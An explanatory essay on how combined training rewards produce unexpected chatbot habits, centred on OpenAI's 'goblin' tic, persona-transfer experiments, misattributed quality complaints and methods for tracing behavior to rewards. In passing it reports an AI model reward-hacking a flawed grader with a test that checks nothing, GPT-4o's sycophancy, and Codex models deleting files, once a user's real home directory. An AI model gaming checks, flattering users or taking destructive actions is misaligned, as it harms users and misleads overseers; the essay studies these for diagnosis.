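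A hidden feedback loop connects two systems through the outside world. In an example from *Machine Learning*, one system on a news site predicts how often people will click each headline, and another uses that prediction to set the font size. Larger headlines attract more clicks, which raise the prediction and make the headlines larger still. Something similar could happen if a chatbot's interface displayed the rating buttons more prominently under answers with high predicted approval. Those answers would collect more thumbs-ups, and the next reward model would score similar answers even higher, although users liked them no better than before.

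All of these loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually, as they may if developers update a model infrequently.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes a verbal habit that built up over several model releases. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the model using the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed at the time. It doesn't give the underlying rates.

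The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described a playful mentor and called for "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The frequency per response, compared with all other responses, was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

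or about 78 times as high.

OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet trend, which should have spread more evenly. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when OpenAI retired the nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, so the main explanation probably isn't that people who choose such a personality talk more about fantasy games. If it were, the mentions should have continued under whatever personality those users switched to.

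OpenAI already suspected its personality training, since the model's mentions of goblins had increased from one release to the next. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

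Comparing outputs for the same task is a sensible design because it controls for some tasks involving more goblins or earning higher scores than others. Group-based algorithms such as GRPO make a similar comparison when they compute advantages, although OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used.

The strength of the result is harder to judge, because OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it examined or how large the score differences were. It must have examined at least 21, since no smaller number can give 76.2%. If the reward had no connection with the words, it would still favor them in 16 or more of 21 independent datasets about 1.3% of the time. Among many rewards, one could reach that level by chance, but OpenAI already had a separate reason to suspect this one.

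The audit also doesn't establish which feature of the responses raised the reward. A response that calls a software bug a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A developer could check by replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the response again. If playfulness in general raises the reward, penalizing goblins may just lead the model to another playful tic. OpenAI found that other creatures had also become tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

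### From one personality to the others

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, so it could not directly explain the third of goblin mentions that appeared without that prompt. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, both with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

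The word "goblin" would rise by a similar proportion in Nerdy responses and in the rest if each update raised its log-odds by a similar amount regardless of the prompt. This is because adding a fixed amount to a rare word's log-odds multiplies its probability by a nearly fixed factor. For example, if the share of responses mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 3% among Nerdy responses, it might rise from 0.013% to 0.04% among the rest. Another reward that favored creature words on ordinary prompts could produce the same pattern. The audit is some evidence against that explanation, since OpenAI mentions only one reward that stood out.

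Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread in experiments partly inspired by the goblin case. They fine-tuned small models under a single system prompt on answers that always included the word "goblin", then tested them under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used the word in 56.0% of its responses under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. Because the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, they show how a habit spreads once a model has learned it, not how a reward creates one.

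The system prompt used in training strongly affected whether a learned behavior also appeared under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, covering two base models, 15 system prompts and four behaviors, including sycophancy and reward hacking. Before training, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activations compared with using no added system prompt. The more a prompt changed them, the more the learned behavior stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They explain this by proposing that all of a model's characters share a default persona, so that training under a bland prompt changes the shared persona, while training under a distinctive one mostly changes the character that prompt sets up.

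If this theory is right, a habit learned under a prompt like Nerdy should stay largely confined to that prompt. The study included a prompt called "Playful Mentor", which sounds very similar, and a model that learned to say "goblin" under it said the word 61.9 percentage points more often under that prompt than elsewhere. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding, because a habit can grow by the same proportion under every prompt and still be 78 times as common under one of them.

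Earlier training can weaken this confinement. When Zhao and colleagues first taught models to mention goblins without a system prompt, and then trained the same habit under a specific one, the average gap between that prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Goblin training also made sycophancy spread more widely when it was trained later, and its gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. If something similar happened in the GPT-5 series, goblins already in the model's ordinary answers would have made the effects of later Nerdy training spread more easily. The evidence for this is weak, though, because it comes from small models trained on answers that all contain the word.

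They also tested whether a habit can spread between prompts through reinforcement learning alone. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, using a grader with a known flaw: the model could get full credit by writing its own test function that checked nothing. After training under one system prompt, the model exploited the flaw while giving a wrong solution in 49.8% of responses under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited the trick. In this case, the behavior spread to other prompts without any supervised fine-tuning.

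Zhao and colleagues propose limiting this spread with a KL penalty that applies only when the model has no added system prompt. In the Qwen goblin experiment, the penalty reduced mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. In the programming experiment, it kept the exploit at or below 0.2% under all four prompts tested. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated the exploit, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

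These results might not fully carry over to training chatbot personalities. In reinforcement learning, the penalty suppressed the exploit even under the prompt used for training. That is ideal when the goal is to stop cheating, but the same penalty might also make it harder for a Nerdy reward to teach the playful style its developers wanted.

### When responses become training data

OpenAI describes a second route, in which the model's own outputs carry the habit into later training. A reward for playful style favors some responses that contain a distinctive word, so the word becomes more common in rollouts. When developers use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, the model becomes more likely to produce the word. This is a direct feedback loop in Sculley and colleagues' sense. The fine-tuning team may also have been an undeclared consumer of the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI doesn't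 say how the data got into the fine-tuning set or who knew about it.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows when such a loop grows. Suppose a share m of the fine-tuning examples comes from the previous model and the rest from people, and reinforcement learning then multiplies the frequency of a word by g. If fine-tuning reproduces the frequency in its data, then

next model's rate = g × [m × previous model's rate + (1 − m) × human rate]

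The rate keeps growing if g × m is greater than 1. With m = 0.6 and g = 2, a word that people use in 0.01% of examples and the current model uses in 0.10% of responses rises to about 0.13% in the next model and 0.16% in the one after. If the developer then removes the reward (g = 1) but keeps reusing the model's outputs, the following model still uses the word in about 0.10% of responses, ten times the human rate.

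OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found "many datapoints" with goblins and gremlins. It doesn't say how many there were, what share came from models, or how the data compares with that of earlier models. Some of the examples would have been legitimate, since people ask for fantasy stories, and OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The evidence for each part of OpenAI's explanation varies.

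| Claim | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favored creature words | Scores for outputs to the same task, with and without the words | That this preference caused the rise under the Nerdy prompt |
| The habit transferred to other prompts | Similar proportional rises with and without the prompt | That Nerdy training caused both |
| Fine-tuning data reinforced the habit | Creature words in GPT-5.5's data | That the words came from rewarded rollouts and made the model use them more |

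OpenAI's account includes no experiment that directly tests the inferred links. OpenAI could test them by training one model without the Nerdy reward, another without the creature examples, and a third without either. If the habit spread mainly through reuse of the data, removing the examples should greatly reduce mentions of goblins on ordinary prompts, even with the reward still in place. The explanation is convincing overall because the habit appeared everywhere it should have, but the relative importance of the two routes is unknown.

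### Why the goblins outlasted Nerdy

Retiring the Nerdy personality removed a system prompt that people could use, but it didn't change any model's parameters. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 by the time it identified the cause. That model launched without the personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4 did. The creature words in its fine-tuning data are one likely reason. OpenAI may also have trained it with the Nerdy reward, but hasn't said so.

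OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. Users noticed it too after the model's release in April 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem*, people who connected the model to OpenClaw, a tool for running autonomous agents, found that it kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI relied on an added instruction in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The instruction exempts creatures that are clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without it.

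This instruction resembles the first layer of a correction cascade, because it compensates for a habit the model still has. It may not fully work. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. The fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered out training data with creature words. Removing only one would have been riskier, because the reward could have taught the habit again and the data could have preserved it without a reward, as in the calculation above. OpenAI's account includes no results for a model trained entirely after these fixes.

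Filtering by word requires someone to know which words to look for. A search for "goblin" would not have found the pigeons. Some experiments suggest that filtering could also miss a preference that leaves no visible trace in the data. In the best-known example of this effect, called subliminal learning, a model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A copy of the model trained on those numbers then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often.

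Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, looked for the same effect in ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase statements on unrelated subjects. They discarded inaccurate paraphrases and any that contained words associated with the animal, then trained another copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. This copy's preference for the animal was 19.1 points higher for dolphins, and 11.1 points higher for eagles, than that of a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. The effect was small for two other animals and not significant for owls. The preference for dolphins transferred almost as strongly when the sentences insulted dolphins.

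Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give reasons to doubt that this matters much for a developer like OpenAI. LoRA is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in no more than 13.1% without a system prompt, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method isn't public, so their result may also depend on LoRA.

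Subliminal learning probably played little part in the spread of the goblin references. The words were visible in GPT-5.5's training data, and the model used them under many different prompts, where a preference learned subliminally would probably fade.

### How this differs from the GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI, GPT-4o became sycophantic because several changes together weakened its primary reward. The goblins came from one miscalibrated reward whose effects spread. Comparing component scores on the affected prompts could reveal a shift in the balance between rewards, but not the Nerdy reward's influence on ordinary prompts, because that reward didn't score them. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins because its audit also covered training data from the personality feature.

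The contrast between the goblin habit and the GPT-4o update isn't absolute. A single reward can spread a habit only if the other rewards don't outweigh it, and presumably none of them penalized occasional mentions of goblins. Some people at OpenAI also blamed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy mainly on one signal, users' ratings.

The models' habit of mentioning goblins was less harmful than GPT-4o's flattery but harder to remove. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in about a day by restoring the previous version. Going back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would have reduced the number of goblins without eliminating them, because the habit had been growing since at least GPT-5.1. OpenAI could track the habit by counting a distinctive word in production traffic, rollouts and training data. A tendency to sound slightly too confident could spread by the same two routes, but a simple word search would not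 find it.

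## Changes in chatbot behavior that developers struggled to explain

OpenAI took months to find out why its chatbot kept mentioning goblins, even though it could count the relevant words. Most complaints about chatbots are vaguer. When users say that a model has become lazy, forgetful or less intelligent, the developer first has to work out whether anything has changed. Badly combined rewards are one possible explanation, but several published investigations have found other causes.

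### The "lazy" GPT-4

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 gave poor or incomplete answers, especially when they asked for code. One user got around this by telling the model that they had no fingers and needed it to write everything out. On December 8, OpenAI (2023) replied on X that it hadn't updated the model since November 11, that the change wasn't intentional, and that "model behavior can be unpredictable".

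When some users wondered how a model could change without an update, OpenAI clarified that it didn't mean the model had "somehow changed itself", as Search Engine Roundtable reported. OpenAI said that differences in behavior can be subtle and may affect only some prompts, so customers and employees can take a long time to notice them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. CIO Dive quotes another OpenAI post, which described training chat models as "not a clean industrial process". OpenAI said that two runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different personalities, writing styles and refusal behavior.

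OpenAI responded in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) by announcing a version of GPT-4 Turbo that completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly, to reduce cases of "laziness". In early February 2024, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", Fortune reported. Neither statement gave a cause, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one since.

Several explanations remain possible. The November 11 update may have introduced the problem, with users taking a few weeks to notice. OpenAI's statement covered only the model, so the system prompt or the servers could also have changed. GPT-4 could have learned to leave code unfinished from an overly strong length penalty or from fine-tuning examples, and an instruction to be brief could have the same effect without any training. One reply to OpenAI's post suggested that a model that knows the date might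 imitate people by doing less in winter. This is speculation, but OpenAI could test it by giving the same model the same tasks with different dates.

### Rival causes and how to test them

At least seven things can make a chatbot seem to have changed.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| New model parameters | Old and new versions behave differently on the same prompts and servers | Records show the same parameters throughout |
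| New system prompt or settings | Restoring the old ones fixes the problem | The problem also occurs without them |
| Serving errors | Faults cluster on certain hardware or software | All servers give the same probabilities as a trusted reference copy |
| Routing between models | Bad answers come mostly from one model or group of servers | The same model answered before and after |
| Memory features | Turning memory off fixes the problem | New accounts have it just as often |
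| Different users or tasks | Average ratings fall, but results on fixed prompts don't | The same people have more trouble with the same tasks |
| Perception | People rate stored old answers lower than they used to | People who don't know which answers are newer prefer the old ones |

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures that developers' monitoring misses, adds that answers tend to get worse as prompts get longer, a cause that is easy to overlook.

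A change in rewards affects users only when developers deploy a model with new parameters. Even then, a change in behavior could come from new fine-tuning data or ordinary variation between training runs. A new system prompt can also expose a habit the model learned from an older reward, in which case restoring the old prompt would fix the problem without showing where the habit came from.

Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a model has changed when they access it through an API, a connection for their own software. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that if the provider reveals token probabilities, sending one token and requesting one back can be enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. A method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's output, because it uses prompts on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters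 the answers.

Neither method can show that a reward caused a change in behavior, because providers also alter their software and hardware. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the configuration behind a dated model name can change while the name stays the same.

### Two versions of GPT-4 on the same prompts

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, using the default system prompt and little randomness. Both versions of each model received identical prompts, so changes in users could not affect the comparison.

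GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in its March version to 51.1% in its June version. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version provided, but the June version gave only an answer, and the average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. But GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime-number task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, and GPT-4's score on questions that required several searches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%.

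Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. Randomness explains little of this, since running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's.

The drop in coding scores came from formatting. The June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in Markdown marks, which prevented it from running. Without those marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones.

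Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, had objected to the first version of the paper, which didn't include that check. They argue that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training and that later fine-tuning mostly changes whether it displays them. The first version also tested only prime numbers, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always "composite". They concluded that both were equally bad at the task.

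The 84.0% and 51.1% figures come from the revised paper, whose test used equal numbers of primes and composites. Its results support part of the objection, because the June model called about 99% of all the numbers composite. But the March model can't have given the same answer every time, since that would have scored 50%. The disagreement probably comes from the choice of composites, since Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30, while the revised test included easy composites such as even numbers.

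The comparison is good evidence that GPT-4's behavior changed, but it can't show why. A preference reward or new fine-tuning examples could have taught the model to use Markdown, which makes code easier to read in a chat window. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a user whose prompts stop working gains little from knowing that the capability still exists.

### When users become harder to please

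People's standards can change even when a model doesn't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. All the models were fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

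In 2024, voters became less satisfied but did not change which model they preferred, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The drop in satisfaction also appeared among repeat voters, whom the site identified by network address, so new users can't fully explain it. Harder prompts might explain some of it, but it persisted after the researchers controlled for difficulty, language and other features.

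The complaints about lazy GPT-4 fall within this period, but they were about unfinished code, which a gradual change in standards explains poorly. Such a change matters more for rewards based on user feedback. If a developer combines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from different years, the same answer might count as good in one year and bad in the next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu show that comparison with fixed models can correct most of this shift. Subtracting the monthly change measured on other models' votes reduced the average trend from 1.40 points to 0.19.

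In a reader poll described in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026), more than 60% of over 1,200 respondents said Google's Gemini had become worse. An ordinary poll can't show whether the model got worse or users' standards rose. Routing between models might have contributed to the perceived decline. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* reports that Gemini can choose between models automatically and that paying users who reach some limits can continue with a less capable one. But the poll provides no evidence that this was the cause.

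### Bugs that looked like a worse model

Anthropic has twice traced widespread complaints to problems outside its models' training. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the first case, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes the second, which involved its coding assistant.

| Product and year | Cause | Start | Fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
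| Claude, 2025 | Routing of ordinary requests to servers for very long inputs | August 5 | September 4 | 30 |
| Claude, 2025 | Configuration error that inserted stray Thai or Chinese characters | August 25 | September 2 | 8 |
| Claude, 2025 | Compiler bug that could drop the most probable token | August 26 | September 4 and 12, depending on the model | 9 and 17 |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
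| Claude Code, 2026 | Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Claude Code, 2026 | System prompt limits on answer length | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

In 2025, a routing error initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, reports that the company had identified the causes by September 12, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

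Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints surged on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

The compiler bug resembles the accidental restraints described earlier. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related fault. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. Anthropic could not reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

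When users complained about Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic could quickly rule out new parameters and serving errors because its API was unaffected. But the three changes responsible affected different users at different times, and people reported very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). One change introduced a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, but only after a session had been idle for over an hour. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Another change, lowering the reasoning effort, was a deliberate trade-off. Internal tests had shown that it slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter, but users preferred the higher setting.

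The length limits in Claude's prompt were 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. Several weeks of testing found no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The company says the limits harmed coding in combination with other prompt changes. Instructions that were reasonable individually had combined badly, as reward components can, although no training was involved.

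### Explanations that remain partial

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex that had increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex a month earlier. The company's usage and main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large cause. The team thought a combination of smaller problems and changes in how people used Codex was responsible.

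Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the Codex team removed it. More sessions also used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that repeated compaction reduced performance. A bug in how Codex selected tokens made it switch languages in the middle of an answer, but this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team ruled out two months of prompt changes and the web search feature as causes.

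The team also found two habits in GPT-5-Codex itself. It sometimes deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it, and it retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits. The team said it had designed the model to be very persistent, and it planned to improve file handling in future models. Rewards might have encouraged both habits, but the team didn't discuss how training produced them.

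OpenAI's later statements about Codex were also incomplete. In May 2026, Codex lead Thibault Sottiaux said the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" about 48 hours of worse performance from GPT-5.5. Editor J, who reported this secondhand in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, found no later postmortem. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when users gave the model full access without protections and it tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary one, then deleted the real one by mistake. His explanation did not cover why the model had learned to take that risk.

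### Linking a change to rewards

The same change in a chatbot's behavior can have very different causes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages after reinforcement learning that didn't reward language consistency, Claude inserted Thai characters because of a server setting, and Codex switched languages because of a token-selection bug. An unexplained change is therefore weak evidence that rewards have interacted badly. A user's complaint supports that explanation only to the extent that the complaint would be less likely if something else were the cause.

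To rule out other causes, a developer needs to record which model answered each request, along with the system prompt, settings, memory use, server software and hardware. Codex's improved feedback tool provided some of this information by linking a reported conversation to the hardware that processed it. The developer also needs a dated list of changes and every version's stored answers to a fixed set of prompts. Willison (2023) argued during the earlier dispute over GPT-4 that the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story", because customers were building software on a model that changed without documentation.

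If the records show that new parameters caused the change in behavior, the developer still has to separate the effects of the rewards from those of the training data and chance. Restoring an older model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can't separate them because it reverses all the training changes at once. The developer would need the scores from each reward during training, the fine-tuning data, and repeated training runs without the suspected reward.

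## Finding out what a blended reward optimizes

A developer who knows that new parameters changed a model's behavior can look for the responsible reward in several ways. If they have the reward code, the rollouts and a budget for new training runs, they can test a suspected reward directly. An outside researcher may have only the finished model and have to infer the reward from its behavior.

### With the reward code and the rollouts

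The easiest test is to score matched pairs. The developer takes a rollout, has another model add or remove the suspected behavior without changing anything else, and scores both versions with every reward component. The weighted differences add up to the net incentive for the behavior, and the individual differences show which components it comes from.

In its goblin audit, OpenAI instead compared outputs that the model had already written. Such outputs are easier to collect, but they differ in many ways at once. For example, *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares high-reward and low-reward responses from GRPO training, whose median lengths are 1,211 and 453 words. With a gap that large, any feature that is more common in long answers will seem to explain the reward.

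Editing avoids this problem, although a reward model may give an edited response a lower score just because the edit reads awkwardly. The developer can estimate this effect by making an edit of the same size that is unrelated to the behavior.

Regression uses the rollouts as they are. The developer measures features of each response, such as its length, the presence of flattery and the number of defects it names, and fits

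total reward = prompt average + b₁ × (feature 1) + b₂ × (feature 2) + … + error

Each b estimates how much the reward changes with one feature when the others stay the same. In an invented example, flattering reviews are 200 words longer than plain ones, and the blend adds 0.05 for every extra 100 words and subtracts 0.04 for flattery. A regression on flattery alone gives it a coefficient of +0.06 (0.10 − 0.04), but including length as well gives −0.04. Both coefficients are useful for predicting what the policy will learn. Flattery may well increase early in training, because flattering reviews get higher rewards. Later the policy could learn to write long reviews without flattery, which get 0.04 more than equally long flattering ones.

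Regression works poorly for rare behaviors. If 0.2% of responses flatter the user, 10,000 rollouts contain about 20 examples. Matched pairs avoid this problem because the developer creates the flattering version.

A developer can also log how strongly each component pushes on the model during training. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, did this while training small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics without giving them the correct answers. Their cluster-voting reward pays each rollout according to the share of rollouts for the same prompt that reach the same final answer. Their self-certainty reward pays the model for assigning confident probabilities to its tokens. The two had equal nominal weights. (The cluster-voting score also included a small formatting reward.)

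Adding the raw scores before normalizing made the gradient from self-certainty 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from cluster voting throughout training. Normalizing each reward separately made the two gradients similar in size. The imbalance also hurt the model. After 280 steps, the model trained on the raw sum solved 46.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 67.2% for the model trained with separately normalized rewards.

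To save compute, Joarder and colleagues measured the size of each reward's gradient with respect to the log-probabilities of the tokens in the rollouts, rather than with respect to the model's parameters. Both rewards act on the same tokens through the same formula, so the ratio of these gradients is close to the ratio of the rewards' standard deviations, which a developer could calculate from the logged scores. Logging the gradients is therefore mainly useful for checking that the training code applies the effective weights the developer expects.

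The size of a gradient also does not indicate which behavior it encourages. Two large gradients can cancel out, and pushes of equal size on the log-probabilities can change the parameters by different amounts.

### With the compute to retrain

Each ablation requires another training run, and the result can mislead when more than one reward causes the behavior. If two rewards each produce flattery on their own, removing either one changes little, and the developer may wrongly conclude that neither is responsible.

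A factorial design avoids this by training a model with each combination of changes. The interaction between two changes is the effect of the first when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. Joarder and colleagues' results come close to a two-by-two design. The two changes are adding cluster voting to self-certainty and adding a penalty called KL-Cov, which applies to the 2% of tokens that most reduce the variety of the model's output. The table gives GSM8K scores for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

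| Training | Best score | Score at step 160 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty alone | 72.9% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| Self-certainty and KL-Cov | 72.6% | 46.2% | Below 1% |
| Self-certainty and cluster voting | 73.2% | 69.5% | 1.1% |
| All three | 73.0% | 68.3% | 64.9% |

Only the two changes together prevented collapse through the end of training. The model trained on self-certainty alone eventually repeated a template, which it could write with great confidence, in which it introduced a first step but never reached an answer.

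The interaction between KL-Cov and cluster voting depends heavily on when the developer measures it. At step 160 it is −25 points (68.3 − 69.5 − 46.2 + 22.4), because KL-Cov helps only when cluster voting is missing. In the final scores it is about +63 points. A developer who compared only the best scores would conclude that neither component mattered.

The run with self-certainty and KL-Cov used a weaker penalty and ended 60 steps earlier than the others, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the rewards and KL-Cov. The result also changed with model size. A 3-billion-parameter model with both rewards scored 80.4% on GSM8K after 340 steps without KL-Cov and 80.1% with it, but on harder problems from MATH500, the penalty raised its score from 47.4% to 62.2%.

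The size of an interaction also depends on the unit of measurement. In the earlier invented example, where two changes were each safe alone but not together, the interaction is about 18 percentage points when measured in the flattery rate but zero when measured in log-odds.

In a full factorial design, each change that can be on or off doubles the number of recipes to train. Five changes give 2⁵ = 32 recipes, and measuring the variation between runs requires training some of them more than once. Testing each change alone and then all five together takes only six runs, but it can't show which combination causes a problem.

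A fractional design uses a carefully chosen subset of the recipes. Those six plus the ten with exactly three changes switched on make 16 runs, half of the full set. Each change is on in eight of these runs and off in the other eight, so every run contributes to the estimate for every change. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two eight-run averages has a standard error of 0.5σ, compared with 1.4σ for the difference between two single runs.

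This half-size design can't separate the interaction between any two changes from the interaction among the other three. Statisticians usually accept this because they expect three-way interactions to be small. That may be a poor assumption for an incident like the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI tentatively attributed to several changes acting together.

For five changes, A to E, a quarter-size design needs only eight runs but can make the wrong change look responsible for an effect. One such design switches D on whenever A and B are both on or both off, and treats E the same way with respect to A and C. If A and B together make 20% of responses sycophantic and nothing else has any effect, two of the four runs with D on have 20% sycophancy, and all the other runs have none. D therefore appears to add 10 percentage points, as much as A and B each appear to add. Training a few more recipes, such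 as A and B without D, would show that D has no effect.

### With only the trained and reference models

Without the reward code, a researcher can try to work backwards from the model. The first section gave the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

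Here x is the prompt, y is a response, π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference and Z is the constant from the original formula. The first term is easy to compute if both models' token probabilities are available. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as a sum over tokens of the difference between each token's log-probabilities under the two models. Computing the second term would require a sum over every possible response, which is impractical. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a researcher compares two responses to the same prompt.

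Suppose a code review that opens with praise has a log-probability of −40 under the trained model and −43 under the reference model. Without the praise, the same review has log-probabilities of −38 and −37, respectively. The log-ratios are +3 and −1, so with a β of 0.05, the reward is 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 higher for the version with praise. The plain version is still more likely under the trained model, but training has shifted probability toward the flattering one.

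The formula recovers the combined reward but doesn't show how much each component contributed. It also leaves out a constant for each prompt, which no method could recover from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A researcher therefore can't tell whether the blend gives higher rewards to code reviews than to poems. Outsiders usually don't know β either, so they can't determine the scale of the reward.

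A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes training reached its optimum. If a run stops when the log-ratios are halfway to their optimal values, the same calculation gives 0.10 instead of 0.20. Since models learn some rewards much sooner than others, an unfinished run can also make the rewards learned first look more important than they are. If developers remove the KL penalty, as Z.ai did for GLM-5's reasoning stage, β is zero and the formula doesn't apply.

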